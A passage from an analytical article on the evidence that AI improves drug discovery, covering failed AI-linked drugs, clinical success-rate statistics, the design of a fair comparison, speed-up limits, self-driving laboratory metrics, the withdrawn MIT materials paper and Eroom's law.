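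To measure what the algorithm adds, researchers would need to give every patient an individual vaccine, with the algorithm choosing the mutations for half of them and a simpler rule choosing for the rest. Neither trial did this. Primack and Rychlewski also point out that making a decision about each patient, as the software does, is different from developing a new drug for everyone. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can find good targets for diseases that many people share.

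### Why five other drugs failed

Judging AI by a drug's failure requires knowing why the drug failed. If the target was wrong, the failure counts against the software if it chose that target, but if people chose the target and the software only designed a molecule for it, the software may have worked well.

| Drug and company | What software contributed | Last stage | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
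| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | The target | Phase 2 | Target |
| REC-994, Recursion | The match between an existing compound and a disease | Phase 2 | Too little benefit, for unknown reasons |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | The molecule | Phase 1 | Safety; unclear whether the target or the molecule caused the harm |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | The target | Early trial | Unknown |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | The molecule | Phase 1 | Unknown |

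BEN-2293 was an eczema ointment. BenevolentAI's software worked from a knowledge graph, a map of connections drawn from scientific papers. *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*, a 2026 MedCity News opinion article by the consultant Andrew Ryscavage, says the data suggested that the molecule worked as designed but that acting on its target did not help patients. If so, BEN-2293 is the clearest example, of the five, of the AI's own contribution failing. Proving this would require measurements showing that the ointment blocked its target in patients' skin.

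Recursion found REC-994 by using AI to analyse images of cells. It hoped the compound would treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. The Phase 2 trial, like rentosertib's, had safety as its primary endpoint and met it. But it produced little evidence that the drug worked, according to *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025). Recursion kept following patients and dropped the drug in May 2025, when the longer-term data showed no sustained improvement.

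Recursion told Rogelberg that its decision to shelve several drugs was "data-driven" and a planned result of its merger with Exscientia. Both reasons can be true, and a company that is cutting costs is more likely to drop a doubtful drug. It is harder to find out why the compound may not have worked because Recursion chose it for its effect on the appearance of cells, which left researchers with no single target to check. The cells may have been a poor model of the disease, or too little of the drug may have reached the vessels in the brain.

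Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, in August 2025 after two patients died in its Phase 1 trial. The company judged that the drug had contributed to the deaths, although it also saw signs that the drug acted on the cancer. SGR-2921 blocks CDC7, an enzyme cells use to copy their DNA. The harm may have come from some other effect of the molecule or from blocking CDC7 in healthy cells. In the second case, a better molecule would not have solved the problem. Schrödinger's simulation software also helped to design zasocitinib, which has produced one of the field's best results.

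Verge Genomics used AI to choose the target of VRG50635, a drug it hoped would treat amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug did not get past an early trial. This result alone doesn't show whether the target, the molecule or the trial was at fault. Drugs for ALS fail so often that one more failure is only slight evidence against Verge's method.

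DSP-1181 was an early success story for AI because Exscientia designed it for Sumitomo in about 12 months. The companies announced its Phase 1 trial in January 2020 and dropped it the next year, when it did not meet their criteria. MedCity News gives no further detail, so the reason could be how the body handled the molecule, what effects it had, or a stricter standard than another company might have set.

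### The next results

Generate Biomedicines is running two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would receive every six months. Each trial is expected to enrol 786 people, and the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Tezepelumab, an approved antibody, already acts on the same protein, so these trials will mostly test the new molecule rather than the choice of target.

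Isomorphic Labs has no clinical results yet. MedCity News reported in August that the company had moved its first human trials back to the end of 2026. As of November, it had not started one. Even if it doses its first patient soon, evidence that an Isomorphic drug helps patients is likely years away.

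## Comparing the success rates of AI-linked and other drugs

A success rate for AI-linked drugs has to come from a count of every such drug that finished a phase. Zasocitinib's success and the failures of five other drugs do not show whether AI-linked drugs succeed more often than others, because journalists and analysts single out drugs for being first, promising or spectacularly disappointing. The most widely repeated rates come from a 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today* by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They are 80% to 90% for Phase 1 and, based on ten drugs, about 40% for Phase 2.

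### What the consultants counted

Jayatunga and colleagues looked only at "AI-native" biotechnology companies, which build their research around AI, so they may have missed AI-linked drugs from large pharmaceutical companies. They found 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015, including some repurposed drugs. About half of the molecules in Phase 1 and Phase 2 were for cancer.

By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase 1, and 21 of those (88%) had succeeded. Ten had completed Phase 2, and four of those had succeeded. These counts come from *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study. The review *Redefining drug discovery* gives the same Phase 1 counts.

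The summary calls the 21 drugs successful without defining success. It could mean that a trial met its goals, or that the company started the next phase, which is how the trade group BIO counts. A drug can meet its trial goals and still not advance. Recursion dropped REC-994 even though it had met its main goal in Phase 2. DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile in Phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but its developers did not take it further. If four of the 21 successes never started Phase 2, the Phase 1 success rate by BIO's definition would be 17 of 24, or 71%.

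### What 24 results and ten results can show

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For four successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate at which four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would occur that rarely.

| Phase | Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rates used for comparison |
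|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

The Phase 1 result is hard to explain by luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, the chance of 21 or more successes among 24 drugs would be only about 1.3%.

The Phase 2 result is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. If AI made no difference and the true rate were 29%, four or more of ten drugs would succeed about 32% of the time. If AI had doubled the rate to roughly 60%, four or fewer would succeed about 17% of the time.

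Commentators have drawn different conclusions from the same 40% success rate. The data company PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI-linked drugs do better, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The study's summary describes the rate as comparable to the historical range of 30% to 40%. Insilico's 2025 paper on rentosertib also states that AI-discovered drugs have had "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" to others. Ten results are too few to support either conclusion. A sample this small could miss even a large difference, so not finding one is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

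### Other explanations for the Phase 1 result

The confidence intervals allow for luck but not for differences between AI-linked drugs and the drugs behind the historical averages.

One difference may be the choice of target. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' observation that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety or with how the body handles a drug are less likely. Suppose drugs for familiar targets pass Phase 1 70% of the time and drugs for unfamiliar ones 45%. If familiar targets make up 80% of AI companies' programmes but 40% of everyone else's, the AI companies' drugs will pass 65% of the time and the others 55%, even if AI contributes nothing. Jayatunga and colleagues accept that well-validated targets may have helped. They also suggest that AI is good at designing molecules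 with drug-like properties, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Repurposed drugs are a more obvious problem, because people have usually tolerated them in earlier trials. They made up about 15% of the AI pipeline by 2023, but they dominated it before 2020, and the older programmes had had the most time to finish. If eight of the 24 drugs were repurposed and all eight passed, 13 of the 16 new molecules would have passed. Their success rate would still be 81%, but the confidence interval would run from 54% to 96% and no longer exclude the historical rates.

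The industry's Phase 1 pass rate has fallen from over 75% to below 40% since 2006–2008, so the comparison depends on which period is used. If the true rate were 75%, a result at least as good as the AI companies' 21 of 24 would occur about 12% of the time. Their result looks far better against the more recent rate. Trial design could also skew the comparison, because an AI company that tested its drug in healthy volunteers would pass more easily than a rival that enrolled patients and looked for early signs of benefit.

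Several of the six Phase 2 failures had non-technical causes, such as a change in business priorities. Leaving out two of them would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%. Comparing that rate with the historical averages would be unfair unless analysts adjusted those too, because they count a drug as a failure whatever the reason for stopping it.

It is often hard to decide which failures are commercial. Exscientia stopped a cancer drug, EXS21546, in 2023. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that drugs of this type had limited effect. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* quotes the company as saying that the drug would have difficulty reaching "a suitable therapeutic index", meaning an adequate gap between helpful and harmful doses. An analyst could classify this failure as commercial, or as a failure of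 efficacy or safety.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the companies themselves reported many of the outcomes. Companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure, and three unreported Phase 1 failures would lower the success rate from 88% to 78%.

Unfinished trials can distort the success rate even if every company reports honestly. The number of AI-discovered molecules in trials was growing by more than 60% a year, and at that pace about 61% of all entrants would have arrived in the previous two years. In a hypothetical case, half of all drugs pass Phase 1, but companies announce a pass after one year and a failure after two, perhaps because they spend the second year looking for a partner. The known passes then include one more year's entrants than the known failures, so they are 1.6 times as numerous. This makes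 the apparent success rate 62% (1.6/2.6), although the true rate is 50%. If failures emerged a year sooner than passes, the apparent rate would be 38%. Nobody has measured which delay is longer for AI-linked drugs.

A large share of the drugs in the AI pipeline are cancer drugs, which have unusually low success rates. This difference may have slightly lowered the AI-linked drugs' success rate.

### Newer counts

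Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented a larger survey, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, through the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) in 2026. IntuitionLabs, citing the abstract, reports that 117 AI-enabled drugs and other treatments from 63 companies had entered human trials by 1 December 2025. Of these, 60 (51.3%) had completed Phase 1 and 8 (6.8%) had completed Phase 2.

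These percentages show how far the drugs have got and should not be read as success rates. The 51.3% happens to be close to BIO's Phase 1 pass rate of 52.0%, but the 60 drugs include any that finished Phase 1 with bad results, and the other 57 include any that had only just started. The 6.8% is not a Phase 2 success rate either, because it is a share of all 117 drugs, including those that had not finished Phase 1.

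Haque and colleagues also found eight Phase 2 completions, fewer than the ten Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier. The total number of completions cannot fall over time, so the two teams must have included different drugs or defined completion differently. Another tracker, which IntuitionLabs cites, put the number of AI-designed programmes in trials at over 173 in early 2026.

The most recent success rates come from the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), which also makes a better comparison. Its analysts verified that AI had contributed to each AI-enabled programme, and compared those at emerging companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed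 Phase 3 to analyse.

Comparing similar companies removes some of the problems with historical averages, but Roland doesn't give the comparison group's rate and says only that the group of AI-enabled programmes was relatively small. If that group contained 20 programmes, the confidence interval for its 75% rate would run from 51% to 91%. With 100 programmes, it would run from 65% to 83%. The largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target biologists already knew, so familiar targets could still account for part of the advantage.

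The IQVIA result makes it more likely that the Phase 1 advantage is real. But the surveys probably include many of the same drugs, so the result is not a fully independent confirmation, and adding the counts together would produce a narrower confidence interval than the evidence justifies.

### The projected doubling of success

Jayatunga and colleagues also combined their Phase 1 and Phase 2 rates with historical Phase 3 rates, and concluded that a drug's chance of succeeding in every phase could roughly double. The projection is usually given as a rise from 5–10% to 9–18%.

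The table repeats the exercise with BIO's rates for 2011 to 2020, including 57.8% for Phase 3 and 90.6% for the regulator's review.

| Assumption | Phase 1 rate | Phase 2 rate | Approvals per 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates throughout | 52.0% | 28.9% | 79 |
| AI rate in Phase 2 only | 52.0% | 40.0% | 109 |
| AI rate in Phase 1 only | 87.5% | 28.9% | 132 |
| AI rates in both phases | 87.5% | 40.0% | 183 |
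| AI rate in Phase 1, but the extra survivors all fail in Phase 2 | 87.5% | 17.2% | 79 |

More of the projected gain comes from Phase 1 than from Phase 2, so the gain depends on whether the extra drugs that survive Phase 1 are as likely to work as the rest. At the historical rate, 520 of 1,000 drugs pass Phase 1 and 150 of those pass Phase 2. At the AI rate, 875 pass Phase 1. Many more patients will benefit if the additional 355 are good drugs that older methods would have made toxic or short-lived. But if another company would have dropped them, they will fail later and at greater expense, and approvals will stay at 79.

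AI companies have a motive to advance weak drugs. A small company with one or two candidates and investors waiting for news may start Phase 2 on evidence that would not satisfy a large company with twenty. Its Phase 1 pass rate therefore partly reflects its willingness to continue.

Roland answers this objection with Phase 2 results. If companies were just advancing drugs that would fail later, their Phase 2 success rate should have dropped, and in IQVIA's data it has not. The reasoning is sound, but only if there are enough Phase 2 results to detect a drop. Distinguishing a 17% success rate from a 29% rate takes about 200 completed programmes in each group. Jayatunga and colleagues counted ten. Even if the true success rate were only 17%, four or more of ten programmes would succeed about 8% of the time.

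The projected range of 9–18% is also less precise than it looks, because the two AI rates are uncertain. The lower ends of their confidence intervals would give an approval rate of about 4%, and the upper ends about 38%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the lower one is worse than the industry's existing record.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair study would use public trial registers instead of companies' lists of their own drugs to find every drug that entered Phase 1 in a given period, so that abandoned drugs stayed in the count. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then use documents written before the trials, such as patents and early papers, to decide which drugs were AI-linked and whether AI had chosen the target, designed the molecule or found a new use. The study would match each AI-linked drug with several that were not AI-linked.

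| Match on | Possible rule | Distortion it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the target | An approved drug, earlier human trials, genetic support or none of these | AI companies may prefer familiar targets |
| Disease | The same disease, or at least the same disease area | Success rates differ several-fold between areas |
| Type of molecule | New small molecule, antibody, vaccine or repurposed drug | Repurposed drugs have already passed safety tests |
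| Start year | Phase 1 began within a year of the other drug's | Success rates and trial practices change |
| Size of company | A similar number of drugs in trials | Small companies have different reasons to continue or stop |

The researchers would register the definition of success, the analysis and the closing date before looking at any results, because otherwise they could stop counting after a good year. They would follow every drug for the same time after its first dose so that fast trials don't dominate. They would treat business decisions the same way for both groups, and report the result with and without those decisions.

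The number of drugs needed depends on the size of the improvement. For equal groups, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a rise from 30% to 45%,

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 160.

The study would therefore need about 160 AI-linked drugs that had completed Phase 2 and 160 others. Other drugs are more plentiful, so the researchers could include four for each AI-linked drug, which would reduce the number of AI-linked drugs needed to about 105.

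| True Phase 2 rate for AI-linked drugs, against 30% for others | AI-linked completions needed, equal groups | AI-linked completions needed, four comparison drugs for each |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,370 | 880 |
| 40% | 350 | 230 |
| 45% | 160 | 105 |
| 60% | 40 | 25 |

With only ten completions, even a comparison against a known rate of 30% would detect a true rate of 45% about one time in ten. The 117 treatments in the ASCO survey are also too few, because they would produce only 88 completions if three-quarters passed Phase 1 and all of those finished Phase 2. On the same assumptions, the 173 programmes in the broader count would produce about 130 completions. That would be enough for the design with four comparison drugs, but the trials would take years and the looser definition of an AI drug would have to be acceptable.

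Comparing Phase 2 rates alone would also favor companies that drop more drugs in Phase 1. A better main measure is the share of all drugs entering Phase 1 that succeed in Phase 2. If 52% of both groups passed Phase 1, a rise in the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 45% would raise that share from about 16% to 23%. Detecting that increase in the share would take about 400 drugs entering Phase 1 in each group.

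The comparison will get harder as more companies adopt AI without publicising it. If a quarter of the drugs counted as conventional had benefited from AI, the conventional group's success rate would be about 34% instead of 30%, and the number of drugs needed in each group would rise from 160 to about 290. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning projects to teams with and without AI software, but they would need a similar number of completed trials, and no single company runs that many.

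## Measuring whether discovery has become faster

Even if AI-linked drugs succeed no more often than others, AI could help by producing the same results sooner or at lower cost. Published speed-ups range from 1.3 times to more than 1,000 times. The largest usually describe a single task, such as reading papers, rather than a whole project.

### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that discovery is faster may refer to candidates proposed per month, the time a candidate takes to reach a given stage, the cost of each validated result, or the number of validated results per year. Each can improve while the others stay the same. The table starts with an invented laboratory that tests 120 candidates a year, a tenth of which pass, on a budget of $2.4 million. Each later row differs from the first by one change and excludes the price of new software and robots.

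| Change | Candidates proposed per month | Months from proposal to result | Cost per validated result | Validated results per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | $200,000 | 12 |
| A model proposes more candidates but picks no better ones | 10,000 | 6 | $200,000 | 12 |
| Robots finish each candidate sooner, but the laboratory starts no more of them | 100 | 3 | $200,000 | 12 |
| Better predictions double the share that pass, and the laboratory halves its testing and budget | 100 | 6 | $100,000 | 12 |
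| The company opens a second, identical laboratory | 100 | 6 | $200,000 | 24 |

The quantities can also move in opposite directions. If the robots in the third row cost an extra $2.4 million a year, results would arrive twice as fast and cost twice as much.

According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a speed-up ratio can be interpreted only if researchers fix what they count and which work they include. The ratio can rise while confirmed findings per unit of resources fall if researchers use easier tests, run more instruments in parallel, or leave out set-up and human labour. The A-Lab's original count of 41 compounds in 17 days works out to 2.4 a day, and the corrected count of 36 to 2.1. The rate is zero, according to the critics' analysis, if only compounds new to science count.

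### The limit when only one stage gets faster

Suppose one part of a process takes a share f of the total time, and a new tool makes that part s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if the improved part took no time, the total speed-up would be only 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

A huge gain on one task may barely change a whole project. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, an article from a US think tank, reports that FutureHouse's Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That is a 1,080-fold speed-up, but the manual estimate may be too high, because it allows almost an hour per paper and researchers skim many of the papers they find. If those 540 hours were part of a 2,000-hour project, the whole project would become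 1.37 times faster.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that current systems could roughly double the speed of research tasks. They think future systems might do mental tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. Even at those speeds, a project would be only 4.6 times faster if mental work took half of its original time, physical work 30%, and waiting for cells to grow or animals to age the other 20%. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

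For the full process of discovering and developing a drug, analysts often use a model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, with data from 13 large companies and Eli Lilly. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) lists the model's stage durations, which add up to 13.5 years.

| Stage | Years | Total speed-up if this stage took no time |
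|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from chosen target to candidate | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Preclinical work | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 1.13 |

If discovery takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years needed to develop a drug, making it instantaneous would still leave nine years, so drugs would arrive at most 1.5 times as fast. Making discovery three times as fast would already make the whole process 1.29 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would raise that to 1.43.

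Trials may take longer now. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval for 2011 to 2020, compared with eight years to launch in the older model. Adding 5.5 years for the earlier stages makes 16 years and lowers the limit to 1.39. But adding up phase lengths can overstate the total, because phases overlap. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the average phase lengths add up to 116 months, although drugs took an average of 81 months from first human dose to submission. The model also leaves out the basic research that identifies a target, so it doesn't count any time AI saves there.

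Faster discovery doesn't by itself produce more drugs. A company that launches one drug a year and starts the same number of projects as before will still launch one a year, after an initial burst in which several arrive early. Speed is still worth money, because investors expect a return for each year their money is tied up. At an 11% annual return, a dollar spent at the start of a programme has to earn back $4.09 by launch if the programme takes 13.5 years, and $2.99 if it takes 10.5.

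### What a higher Phase 2 success rate would do

Raising the success rate does produce more drugs. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the success rates in the same model, including 34% for Phase 2. The number of projects a company needs at any stage for each drug it launches is 1 divided by the product of the success rates from that stage on. This formula appears in *Pharma R&D Productivity*, an online companion to a 2025 update of the model.

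| Stage | Success rate | Projects entering per launch, Phase 2 at 34% | Projects entering per launch, Phase 2 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 51% | 24.3 | 16.5 |
| Preclinical work | 69% | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| Phase 1 | 54% | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Phase 2 | 34% or 50% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Submission to launch | 91% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Raising the Phase 2 success rate from the lower figure to the higher one would increase launches per 1,000 discovery projects from 41 to 61, a rise of 47%. The chance that a candidate entering Phase 1 reaches launch would rise from 11.7% to 17.2%.

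The same proportional rise in success rate at any other stage would increase launches equally, but Phase 2 has the most room to improve because its success rate is the lowest. A later improvement also saves more money, because the company pays for fewer failed projects at every stage up to that point. In the 2010 model, discovery and preclinical work cost $281 million per approved drug, and raising Phase 2 success to 50% would save about $90 million of that. Making early research 32% cheaper would save the same amount, but nothing in Phases 1 and 2.

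Bender and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* by modelling equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development. According to Shaywitz, better clinical success made the most difference, especially around Phase 2. In an OECD essay, Szalay calculates that cutting the failure rate at every step by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. This is plausible because the same change in the 2010 model would raise launches per project started 2.3-fold. Szalay notes that in the earliest stages, however, saving money by running fewer experiments matters more than reducing failures.

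These calculations show where an improvement would be valuable, but they don't show that AI can deliver it. Jayatunga and colleagues counted ten Phase 2 completions, which are too few to show whether AI has delivered such an improvement.

### Koller's estimate for the clinical years

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, estimates in Deep Phenotype that AI can shorten the time between choosing a drug candidate and launching it by 11% to 17%.

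| Part of the timeline | Months | Share AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and following patients | 54 | None | 0 |
| Running the trials, such as opening sites and cleaning data | 26 | 40% to 60% | 10.4 to 15.6 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | None | 0 |
| Preclinical work | 12 | 10% to 25% | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Total | 108 | 11% to 17% | 11.6 to 18.6 |

This would bring drugs to market 1.12 to 1.21 times as fast. If AI also cut discovery from 54 months to 18, drugs would go from chosen target to launch about 1.5 times as fast.

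The 108 months come from the 2010 model, but Koller divided them between following patients and running trials. Phases 2 and 3 take 60 months in the model, and Koller subtracts a few months for opening and closing the trials to get 54. The 26 months are what remains after subtracting the other parts. If patient follow-up took 40% of the timeline instead of 50%, AI could remove 15% to 23%.

Koller's most contestable assumption is that the 54 months cannot shrink. This is often reasonable for a single patient, since computers can't make a slow brain disease progress faster. But a trial's length also depends on when the last patient joins, and Koller counts all the time when recruitment and treatment overlap as follow-up.

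Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial shows how much that choice can matter. Insilico expects to recruit patients for 26 months, follow the last one for 12 more, and have results a month later. Recruiting twice as fast would save 13 of the 39 months, or a third, without shortening anyone's follow-up. Koller's method would treat much of that time as fixed.

Koller acknowledges that earlier signs of benefit could shorten follow-up. Cutting follow-up by a quarter would save another 13.5 months and raise the total reduction to between 23% and 30%. Researchers would first have to show that the early signs predict the later benefit, which also takes years.

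Other parts of the estimate may be too generous. Koller chose the 40% to 60% saving in running trials as the aggressive end of what is plausible. Average recruitment time rose from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to about 18 in 2016–2019. The range of 11% to 17% is therefore a reasonable estimate for trials run much as they are now, but not an upper limit on what AI could do.

### Claims of 12 to 18 months to a candidate

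AI companies most often claim to be faster at reaching a preclinical candidate, the molecule they choose for animal safety studies. Exscientia designed DSP-1181 in about 12 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported taking 18 months for a pulmonary fibrosis drug, compared with the usual five to six years at least, which they describe as more than three times as fast.

A reported discovery time depends on where you start counting. Zasocitinib took Nimbus about nine years from choosing the target, four from the start of its work with Schrödinger, or less than two from the switch to a different site on the protein.

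The end point matters just as much. ITIF also gives a historical average of five to six years for reaching human trials, which come after preclinical work. If the pulmonary fibrosis comparison uses that average, it compares a historical time that includes preclinical work with an 18-month time that excludes it. Adding a year of preclinical work to the 18 months gives 2.5 years, compared with a historical midpoint of 5.5, and reduces the speed-up from 3.7 times to 2.2.

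Familiar targets save time because researchers already have tests for them, often know their structure, and can start from published molecules. They are also popular. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis of the 2024 pipeline in which just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. A company working on a familiar target should compare itself with others working on the same target. Insilico's 18 months is more impressive in this respect because its software also chose the target for its fibrosis drug.

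Companies tend to publicise their quickest projects. If a company's projects take 36 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the fastest of ten will take about 18 months even if the company has not become faster. A fair comparison would use the median of all its projects, including those it abandoned.

ITIF reports a broader count by the Boston Consulting Group, in which 5 of 15 AI-assisted candidates that reached trials got there in under four years. Comparing that with an average of five to six years gives only weak evidence of faster discovery, because some ordinary projects also take under four years. If a fifth of ordinary projects were that fast, a random sample of 15 would include 5 or more fast ones about 16% of the time. The count also leaves out candidates that never reached trials.

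A candidate found quickly also still has to work, and DSP-1181 went no further than Phase 1.

### Acceleration and enhancement in self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory usually searches for the best recipe within set limits, for example by varying temperature and composition. After each experiment, software estimates how well the untried recipes would perform and how uncertain those estimates are, then chooses the next experiment. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains two measures of the advantage of this approach over a reference method.

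The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments each method needs to reach the same target:

AF = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the laboratory.

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments, n:

EF = laboratory's best result after n / reference method's best result after n.

Suppose the reference method picks recipes at random. The chance that n random recipes all miss the best 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at n = 69. If the self-driving laboratory finds one of the best 1% after 12 experiments, its acceleration factor is 69/12, or about 6. For the best 0.1%, random sampling needs 693 experiments to reach the same chance. If the laboratory needs 30, its acceleration factor is about 23. The same laboratory therefore has an acceleration factor about four times as high when the target is harder.

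Suppose the recipes are for an electrolyte. After 12 experiments, the laboratory's best sample has a conductivity of 0.9 millisiemens per centimetre and the best randomly chosen one has 0.6, so the enhancement factor is 1.5. If the median recipe gives 0.5 and the best possible one gives 1.0, the expected enhancement factor cannot exceed 2, however good the software is.

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and about 40% of them reported a direct effort to measure performance. The acceleration factors they collected range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust.

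Only 7 of the 33 listed acceleration factors come from physical experiments with both methods. The other 26 come from replaying stored data or running a computer model. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for ways to make palladium films, in which the software matched 10,000 random samples in 100 steps. Researchers also have more reason to publish a large factor than a small one, so the median for all such laboratories may be below 6.

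The same experiments can support very different claims of improvement, depending on the measure. Gongora and colleagues ran physical experiments to find the toughest version of a barrel-shaped structure, and compared their software with a grid of 600 designs. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result and 56 when it was the software's best. The enhancement factor was 1.2, a 20% improvement.

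Random sampling is the most common reference method, although chemists seldom choose experiments that way. If chemists need only a third as many experiments as random sampling, an acceleration factor of 6 over random sampling is a factor of 2 over chemists. In a direct comparison on stored data, 50 expert chemists and an optimisation program each tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In a simpler search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed 10, an acceleration factor of about 1.3.

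The advantage also changes during a search. Enhancement factors typically peak after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a recipe with four variables. After that, random sampling gradually catches up.

Neither factor measures calendar time. Suppose each experiment takes a day and an acceleration factor of 6 cuts a search from 60 days to 10. If the laboratory took a year to build, it would take eight such searches to make up the time. Shipping also adds delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took 6 months including shipping, compared with 6 to 12 months by usual methods. Its developers suggested that continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks, but had not shown it.

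The comparison time may be a guess. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that a self-driving laboratory found a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, a 12-fold speed-up. Nobody ran the slower search, and if it would have taken 30 weeks, the speed-up was only sixfold. Scientists also edited the model during the search to add their knowledge of the chemistry, so the speed-up was not due to the software alone.

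### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to provide the missing evidence from a working laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it.

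The claim was unusually useful because it covered the gains from new materials through to products. It was also plausible, since gains often shrink between an early result and a finished product, but invented or faulty data can show the same pattern, and outsiders could not check the company's records.

Many people believed the paper. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. None of this added evidence, because everyone relied on the same data.

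MIT carried out a confidential review after others raised concerns about the paper's integrity. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, the university said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion and that MIT had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". It asked the preprint server arXiv and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it. arXiv removed the paper, citing concerns about the validity of the data and incomplete ethics-review requirements, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Toner-Rodgers had not replied to the magazine's request for comment.

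Because the review is confidential, the public does not know exactly what MIT found wrong. Neither the paper's 44%, 39% and 17% figures nor its withdrawal is now evidence of whether AI speeds up materials research.

### Eroom's law

Drug researchers have had much faster tools before, such as cheap DNA sequencing, without getting more drugs for their money. FDA approvals per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a decline that Scannell and Bosley set out to explain and that is known as Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips (OECD, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*).

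*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* estimates that productivity has fallen about 80-fold, halving roughly every nine years. Sixty years at that rate would give a fall of 2^(60/9), or about 102-fold, which is close to the 80-fold estimate.

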